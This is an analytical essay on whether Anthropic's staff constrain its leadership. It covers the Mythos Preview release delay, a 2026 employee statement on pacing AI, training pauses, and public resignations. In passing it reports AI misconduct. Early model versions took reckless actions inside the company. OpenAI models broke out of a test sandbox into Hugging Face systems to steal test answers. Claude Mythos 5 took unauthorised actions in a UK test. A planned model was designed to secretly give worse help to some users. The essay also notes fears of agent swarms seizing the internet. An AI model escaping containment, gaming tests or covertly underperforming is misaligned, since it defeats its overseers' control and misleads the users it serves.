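Mythos Preview was the strongest model Anthropic had trained, and early signs during training worried the company enough to add a new step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, reports that the company spent 24 hours reviewing an early version for misaligned behaviour before letting employees use it widely. The version passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic later disclosed that early versions had taken some reckless actions inside the company, so a day was evidently not long enough to find every problem.

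Mythos Preview caused alarm mainly because hacking tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In late March a security lapse exposed a draft announcement, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "being deliberate" about the release. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, and gave it only to partners who maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws first. It noted that the RSP did not require this restriction.

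On 9 June, Anthropic launched two new Mythos-class models with safeguards against misuse and made one of them, Claude Fable 5, generally available, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reported. Amodei counts the delay from February, when internal use began, 15 weeks before the launch. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes him as writing that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But any model needs some weeks of testing, so the nine weeks between the April announcement and the launch are a fairer lower estimate of the delay that caution added. The lead was real but brief. By October, Constantin notes, Anthropic was warning that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

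Anthropic hasn't named the person who first proposed holding the model back, or described any disagreement about it. Its own testers found the danger, so staff supplied the facts the leaders acted on. The leaders might have done the same with a less worried staff, because they had strong reasons of their own. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a wave of break-ins by Claude's users would have been a disaster for it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #164* that OpenAI gave its less capable GPT-5.4-Cyber a similar limited release in April, soon after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, which is how Amodei says a race to the top should work. Or perhaps any large company would hesitate to sell everyone a model that is skilled at hacking.

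Some people suspected that the Mythos delay was marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* was sympathetic to that view but accepted that the cautious launch might be justified. It also argued that Anthropic's safety decisions repeatedly suit its business, and that this works because the people making them sincerely believe in the safety reasons. If so, employees seldom have a reason to resist those decisions. In October Mowshowitz thought that other, legitimate considerations had forced several of the costly decisions that Amodei listed. He didn't say which, so he may not have meant the Mythos delay.

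Withholding a model from customers also doesn't slow the company that made it. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos from 24 February and could use it to build its successors. The delay gave employees who feared hackers what they wanted, but did nothing for those who feared that AI would speed up its own development. It also took nothing away from the researchers' daily work, which may be one reason why nobody is known to have complained. For those two months Anthropic sold its second-best model, much as Branwen had understood it would. When it released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

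The June launch shows the limits of internal objections more clearly than the delay does. Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 would secretly give worse help to anyone using it to develop leading language models, so as not to speed up less careful developers. Stratechery describes this as the most controversial part of the launch. Anthropic soon gave way and agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a correction on this dated 11 June, two days after the launch. Some employees must have known of the plan, since they built it. Either few employees saw the problem or those who did lost the argument. The company changed course only once outsiders could see what it was doing.

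Shortly after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of the new models because of a reported way around the safeguards. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to comply. No employee protest is known to have taken a Claude model off the market.

### Whether Anthropic releases less often than its rivals

If worried staff generally slowed Anthropic's releases, one might expect it to release models less often than OpenAI or Google. The table lists the main models each company released in 2024 and 2025. It leaves out smaller models and updates that kept the same name, and a different rule for what to include would change the counts by one or two.

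| Company | Main releases | Number | Longest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2024: Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June). 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | 7 | About 8 months |
| OpenAI | 2024: GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (September). 2025: GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | 7 | Over 5 months |
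| Google | 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December). 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | 4 | About 10 months |

Anthropic kept pace with OpenAI and released nearly twice as many models as Google. Its longest gap between releases, from June 2024 to February 2025, is shorter if one counts the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October under the same name. The ten-day delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for very little of that gap.

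Anthropic then released models faster, with five in about four months. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 at the end of May and Fable 5 twelve days later. In February, critics who had once blamed OpenAI for rushing its tests complained that Anthropic now left only a month or two between models and gave outside testers just days with each.

These counts are a crude measure of caution. A company can release many small improvements safely or one large one recklessly, and Google's slower pace probably has nothing to do with how much its staff worry. In the spring of 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic and the other leading companies were all behind schedule on their largest models, and none is known to have blamed its employees' fears. Anthropic might also have released models even faster with a less worried staff, since it was growing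 very quickly and its models were increasingly helping to write their successors. But the release dates alone give no reason to think that Anthropic's employees were more worried than those at other companies.

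## The 2026 staff statement and the training delay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement of concern about the speed of AI development. By the end of that day 1,134 people had signed it, 533 of them from Anthropic. Four months later Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next big training run. The signatories had not asked Anthropic to delay anything, though the delay looks like a victory for them.

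### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories see a real risk that AI would then improve faster than anyone could learn to understand or control it, and think society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. So the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

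The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the choice to slow down later, with a neutral body checking that every company obeyed the same rules.

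Anthropic employees who signed therefore made no demands of the company, such as training fewer models, testing them for longer or making commitments. Their position is compatible with the leaders' theory that one careful company shouldn't stop while others carry on. A few people went a little further in comments attached to their signatures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. That would include OpenAI, though he didn't say so or ask it to change.

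The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several of critics' complaints, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. That complaint has some force against the Anthropic signatories in particular, because if 533 employees had refused to work on the next model, it would almost certainly have been late.

### Who signed

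Organisers seem to have collected most of the signatures before the launch, since the total rose only about 6%, from 1,134 on the first evening to more than 1,200 by the following afternoon. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from the end of the first day, has the best breakdown by employer.

If Anthropic grew steadily between its published headcounts, between 13% and 17% of its staff signed the statement. Those headcounts are 2,500, from either February or June, and more than 5,000 in late November, so with steady growth it had roughly 3,200 to 3,950 employees when the statement came out in late July. If the company grew unevenly, the share could have been as low as 11% or as high as 21%.

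The last column of the table shows how small each of the other companies would have to be to match Anthropic's share, assuming that share is 15%.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories | Workforce at which 15% would have signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | About 3,550 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 2,200 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | About 1,270 |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | About 410 |
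| Others | 18 | 2% | |

Google and Meta are far larger than that, and OpenAI probably is too. Most people at Google and Meta don't work on advanced AI, so it would be fairer to compare only those who do, but the list doesn't say enough about people's jobs. Even so, the list is better evidence than the release dates are that Anthropic's employees are unusually worried, or at least unusually willing to say so.

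Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI risked very little by signing the 2026 statement, though, because both companies officially endorsed it, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. About one in twenty of Google's employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, which opposed something their company was doing. Perhaps three times that proportion of Anthropic's staff signed the 2026 statement, but their chief executive signed it too. Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) still stayed anonymous, including at least one from Anthropic, though they may have been more worried about strangers than about their managers.

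The signatures also don't measure how worried each person was. Someone who thought training should stop immediately might have found the statement too weak to sign, while someone with mild concerns might have signed because the rest of her team had.

### When the chief executive signs too

Amodei signed the statement alongside Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, whom its website lists as co-founders. Because both leaders and staff signed it, the statement can't by itself be evidence that staff constrained the leadership.

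In this case, too, the leaders had taken the position first, and in July the staff were mostly agreeing with their employer. In June, Anthropic had floated "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that the company thought any pause would need the leading companies to take part and a credible way to check that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he doubted the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

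It would help to know who signed first. If several hundred employees had already signed when Amodei saw the text, he would have found it awkward to refuse. If he signed early, some of them were following him. The website lists prominent people first, so the order of the names doesn't show who signed when.

The statement could still strengthen the staff's position later. Schulman wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher at Anthropic who privately thought the field was moving too fast now had a list of colleagues who agreed, most of them named. Amodei, her chief executive, had also signed. If he wants governments to be able to slow the industry down, she might ask him what Anthropic could do before they act.

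### The July incidents

Another event that month would have alarmed the leaders whatever their employees thought. The week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. In one of two incidents reported in late July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

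Both companies then paused some of their training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* at the start of September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in August. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who signed the statement as an OpenAI employee, asked whether this was a "Pacing the frontier success story."

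The staff statement probably didn't cause the pauses. Both followed security failures, and by two days after the statement came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Roon seems to have seen the problem, because he went on to suggest that next time the companies should act before a loss of control, not after.

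Anthropic did mention the statement when it announced its pause. It wrote that some senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, and that it would explain in the coming weeks how it intended to contribute. This is the closest the company has come to presenting the signatures as a reason to act. But it said that senior leaders had signed too, so it wasn't describing staff putting pressure on leadership.

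Some of the changes had started earlier, such as Anthropic's move of about 150 product engineers to security work, which began in April. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Amodei's first essay

Amodei kept the company's promise in mid-September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that used the signatories' phrase in its title and linked to their website. He went further than they had, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models and that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months.

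He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that a swarm of agents that were just as poorly aligned but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage, and he feared that in six months to a year such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

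Neither reason concerns his staff. He mentions them near the start, writing that he had grappled with AI's risks and benefits "along with my co-founders and employees" since Anthropic began. That describes them as partners in a long discussion, which may be accurate, but it isn't how someone would describe people who had just changed his mind.

He also explained that he hadn't supported a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023 because he thought the extra time would have been useless. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so working on their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fairly good argument, and it gives an outsider a reason to believe that he changed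 his mind because of the technology, since he had reached the opposite conclusion three years before, when he already employed many people who feared AI.

The essay contained one commitment that didn't depend on anyone else. Anthropic would give embedded evaluators, outside experts from organisations such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with them. The other two steps in his plan, coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian states, required governments to act.

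Embedded evaluators could do some of what people hope safety-minded staff will do. They would see the company's work as it happened, but they wouldn't own its shares or need its leaders' approval to be promoted. Amodei thought outsiders were necessary, which might suggest he didn't consider his own employees a sufficient check. Or he may have thought they were sufficient but that nobody outside the company would believe it.

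Senior staff welcomed the essay. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research and signed the July statement, quoted it and wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Although this warning covered his own company's work, it supported his chief executive's argument, so he did not risk displeasing him.

### What employees were telling reporters in November

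The best evidence of staff pressure appeared six days before Amodei announced the delay. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to stop publicly releasing or training new frontier models, and some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

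This goes much further than the July statement, which only asked the government to prepare for a slowdown. Staff who think their own company should stop training have a real disagreement with leaders who don't. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared their leaders would put profit first.

Mills doesn't separate the two companies in the most relevant passages, so her article doesn't show how many of the people complaining about executives worked at Anthropic. The sources were also anonymous, and people with strong objections are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources, and it would be surprising if none of the critics came from Anthropic, whose staff supplied almost half the signatures in July.

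The dates make the article an unlikely cause of the delay. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had already delayed the pretraining of a model to allow for more security. So the leaders had made that decision by 24 November at the latest, and probably earlier in the month, when the run should have started. Shaya Zarkesh's open letter is also an unlikely cause, because he published it on 26 November. If staff pressure contributed, it was the private pressure that Mills's sources described, and she doesn't report when that began.

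### The measures of 30 November

Amodei announced a group of measures in his second essay on pacing the frontier and proposed a federal law built on similar principles. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describe the details.

| Measure | What Anthropic is doing | Main limit |
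| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining delay | Starting its next generation of models in January, not November, and later still if Amodei isn't satisfied with progress | Other research continues |
| Release pause | Holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Doesn't stop the company using the models itself |
| Waiting period | Not using a model that advances the frontier for capabilities research until 14 days after training it | An experiment, and researchers can go on using older models |
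| Staff transfer | Moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months | About 2% of all employees |
| Embedded evaluators | Giving outsiders access similar to an employee's | They check and report but don't decide |

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about the competition. If Anthropic has a two-month lead over OpenAI, for example, a six-week delay could use up most of it.

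*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model suggests that the 42-day pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a week would be much shorter than the delay itself. The effect is probably small because researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run starts later but produces a better model than it would have in November.

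The 14-day wait should do more, if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland's group estimates that applying it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, but they found that even this would fall well short of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

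These forecasts depend on a model of something that has never happened, so nobody should take the exact numbers very seriously. The forecasters also want a much longer pause than Amodei does. But Lifland praised the waiting period and called the essay a step in the right direction, so he wasn't simply looking for reasons to dismiss it. Other critics were harsher. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

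The delay may help security more than these estimates suggest. Amodei said its main purpose was to better secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Protecting the weights from theft is valuable even if the delay barely changes when the world reaches superintelligence.

The staff transfer is the most interesting measure here because the people leaving capabilities work are the scarce researchers on whom the claim about staff leverage depends. They come from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models), and include several of the most senior leaders. If they asked to move, or refused to keep making models more powerful, they constrained the company directly. But nobody has said publicly whether they volunteered. If Anthropic's leadership reassigned them, the transfer shows leadership's power over staff. Hiring people who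 care about safety would still have helped, because a researcher who joined partly to make AI safe is less likely to quit when her manager moves her to alignment.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could know that Anthropic hadn't just finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. This seems right, and it is a constraint that gets little attention. Hundreds of employees are on record as worried, so Amodei would be taking a large risk if he announced a fake pause. Outsiders can therefore believe him more easily than they could believe a company whose staff didn't care.

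### Why Anthropic did it

Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's recent decision to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He wrote that the company had acted "proactively" and that the delay wasn't due to any incident or credible concern that one had occurred. In that passage he credited the decision to "we" and didn't say who first proposed it.

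His denial rules out only a new incident as the cause of the November delay. The July incidents were half of his stated reason for wanting to slow down at all. The most natural reading is that those incidents and the faster pace of research changed his mind over the summer, and that he acted on his new view in the autumn. OpenAI's behaviour supports this, since it also paused training after the breach and told Mills in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The two companies have rather different cultures but became more cautious within months of the same events, so the events probably mattered more than either company's culture. But OpenAI's staff had also signed the statement in large numbers, so both companies had worried workforces.

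Anthropic also had a political reason for these measures. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI. A company that wants to influence such a bill has more credibility if it already does some of what it recommends. Amodei said something close to this when he described the measures as a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in his proposed principles. This could easily explain the 14-day wait, which is a small version of a rule he wants Congress to pass. It explains the transfer of 100 researchers less well, since a much smaller commitment would have impressed politicians.

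It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company gave up some of its lead and some revenue from delayed launches, but investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before, and rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay. The shares might have risen anyway, or because investors had expected worse, such as a longer delay.

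OpenAI also made the choice easier, because a company gives up less by slowing down if a close rival may do the same. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the July statement, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. On 4 December Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called Pachocki's article valuable but listed three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. One is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

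Eight days earlier, Zarkesh had urged Anthropic to take OpenAI's disclosure seriously and predicted that Anthropic would find a reasonable argument against every limit. Kaplan took the disclosure seriously and found a reasonable argument against the proposed limit. His objection is sound, because two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do after further training. He also wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures. It is impossible to say whether he would have replied so quickly without criticism from a former colleague, but Pachocki's proposal needed some answer in any case.

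The July staff statement can't have forced the delay, because it didn't ask for one and the leaders agreed with it. The internal arguments that Mills described are a more plausible cause. By the autumn Amodei knew that some researchers wanted training to stop, and Jacob Coxon had already resigned publicly over the danger. A six-week delay and a transfer of staff to safety work would have been a moderate response to people who wanted much more. If Amodei intended it that way, his employees constrained him without persuading him to stop training. But there's no direct evidence that he did, and he had enough other reasons for both measures.

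Amodei did describe one way employees influence AI companies. In the second essay he wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason, and those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that candidates might exaggerate how much they cared about the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

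If recruits have this much influence over companies that fail to hire them, they should also have some over Anthropic, which would lose its hiring advantage if it became careless. Their influence would favour measures that a recruiter can describe in a sentence, such as a delay or a waiting period. They have less influence over a promise that has already helped to attract them. Anthropic recruited people with the help of its pledge to pause, later dropped the pledge, and kept most of those recruits.

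January may be a better test than November was of whether staff can constrain Amodei. He has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment, and the employees doing that work will know better than he does whether the work is ready. If they tell him it isn't and he starts the run anyway, they will have failed to constrain him despite having time, information and his own stated standard to support them.

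## Resignations and public dissent

If Dario Amodei starts the January training run against the advice of the people working on its safety, they can still resign, or object publicly without knowing what the consequences will be. In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with public warnings, and two of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote and kept their jobs.

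### How leaving could restrain the leadership

When someone resigns, the company loses their skill, which matters most when few others have it. Coxon researched pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and Anthropic needs people who understand pretraining to build its next model. But one researcher's departure rarely delays a project for long, so leaders have more reason to care if they think others will follow.

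A threat to leave is usually more powerful than leaving. If a researcher threatens to leave over a plan, the chief executive can keep her by dropping it, but once she has left, dropping it usually won't bring her back. OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave, and never had to do so. Neither Sharma nor Coxon has described making such a threat to Anthropic.

A public resignation also embarrasses the company, and Anthropic has more to lose from this than most. It has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Coxon's accusation that it was "gambling with our lives" contradicted that image about two months before its shares began trading.

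Colleagues and recruits may also treat a resignation as evidence, since the person leaving saw much of what the people staying have seen. Coxon appealed to other researchers to consider whether to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

### Replacements and unvested shares

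Anthropic can usually cope with a departure, because few people leave and many want to join. When a researcher leaves over safety, her replacement has probably heard why and applied anyway.

Leaders learn nothing about safety from most departures. If a company of 4,000 lost a tenth of its employees each year, about eight would leave every week, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a better offer. Leaders would have trouble distinguishing these employees from a researcher who quietly left over safety concerns.

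Money is probably the strongest deterrent to resigning. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments, and anyone who leaves loses the unvested shares. Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic in the first six months.

Resigning costs employees more as Anthropic's valuation rises, because they give up shares they have not yet earned. A hypothetical engineer who joined in September 2025 with shares worth $1 million, vesting evenly over four years, would still have had five-sixths of them to earn in May 2026. By then Anthropic's valuation had risen from $183 billion to $965 billion. Even after allowing for dilution from newly issued shares, leaving would have cost her between $3 million and $4 million. Long-serving employees would lose less because they have already earned most of their original shares. If Anthropic's earliest recruits were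 also its most safety-minded, as former employees suggest, the people most likely to object are among those who can best afford to leave.

### Contracts that keep leavers quiet

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, told the New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports and told former employees it would not enforce them.

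Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that summer that the company had asked some departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who was then Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested shares, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission, that it had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that it would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He also said that people were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, answered that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing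 it, though the company had since released him.

This makes the lack of public criticism from former staff before mid-2024 less reassuring than it looked. Companies usually offer severance to people they want to leave, who are more likely than most to have criticisms. Anthropic then went further than McCandlish had promised. Since October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has not allowed a non-disparagement clause to stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. The board can change this policy, but withdrawing the protection would be embarrassing.

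Former employees must still keep Anthropic's secrets. This is reasonable, because the company holds valuable research and has to protect information about weapons, but it means they may be unable to publish the evidence for the conclusions they state.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma led Anthropic's research team on safeguards against misuse, and his last day was 9 February 2026. In his letter to colleagues, which he published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that in two years there he had studied sycophancy (the tendency of AI models to flatter their users), developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into use. He praised his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions.

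He left because he thought the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and because he wanted to write and perhaps study poetry. In the passage most relevant to Anthropic, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself and in the company, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he didn't name a decision or a person.

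He wrote in a footnote that he had covered this in more detail in two internal documents, one of them called *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He wanted to share them, but his confidentiality agreements prevented it. So outsiders have a vague letter and the titles of two documents that may be much more specific. The quoted title suggests he thought Anthropic's accountability needed strengthening, but not necessarily that the company had behaved badly.

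Anthropic issued the new RSP, which dropped the promise to pause, 15 days after Sharma left. Staff had already seen a near-final version, so he may well have known about the change, but he didn't mention it in his letter. If he opposed the change, his departure didn't stop it.

He may have achieved more before he left. He wrote that he was especially proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", and in the same month Anthropic gave staff more ways to report possible breaches of the RSP. Nobody has said publicly that the two are connected.

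### Jacob Coxon's warning

Coxon, then 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Coxon's posts reached far more people than similar earlier warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 100 million views within two days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Sharma's. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million by 13 September and thought the posts spread further because Coxon's colleagues had confirmed what he wrote. That probably helped, but Coxon's message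 was also much blunter than Sharma's, and it came weeks after AI models had broken into real companies' systems. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had clearly prepared the announcement.

He also gave up money. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would mean he stayed about two months. His giving up the shares is good evidence against the view that talk of extinction is a way to advertise AI. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

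He then told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. So he resigned over the company's strategy and what he expected it to lead to. When he called Anthropic irresponsible, he seems to have meant that racing towards self-improving AI is irresponsible even for a company that follows its own procedures.

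His statement supports Anthropic, because he had just accused the company in front of a huge audience and an example would have helped his case. But it is weak evidence, since a pretraining researcher who had been there four months would see few of the decisions where a compromise might occur. He also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. Shaya Zarkesh, who had worked there far longer, made much the same criticism in November.

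### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Within a day, two Anthropic employees had publicly backed Coxon's description of what people there believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

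Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee AI systems, said he was speaking for himself, not the company. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". paddo, citing Fortune, reports that Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

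Neither Hubinger nor Marks appears to have suffered for it. Later that month Hubinger, still an Anthropic employee, publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on pacing. The company also had an ordinary justification for asking staff to stay silent, because it was preparing to sell shares and securities law makes firms cautious about public statements at such times. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's staff can say in public that its technology might kill everyone.

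Hubinger's figure is weaker evidence that staff can criticise the company's decisions, because he wasn't dissenting from its leadership. Amodei had given an even higher figure in his 2022 memo. A harder test would be for an employee to name a planned training run, say that it is wrong and ask the public to help stop it. No serving employee is known to have done so.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Marks as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Coxon agreed, saying he had heard executives privately express fears that they softened for the press. If Marks and Coxon are right, ordinary employees who want to restrain their leaders would have to draw a different conclusion from the same fear, as Coxon did, because they are not more afraid than the leaders are. The employees who told Mills in November that executives had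 lost touch with the risks saw it differently, though some or all of them may have worked at OpenAI.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him that same day as saying "We need to slow down." According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

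Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon wrote that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that nobody should launch the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

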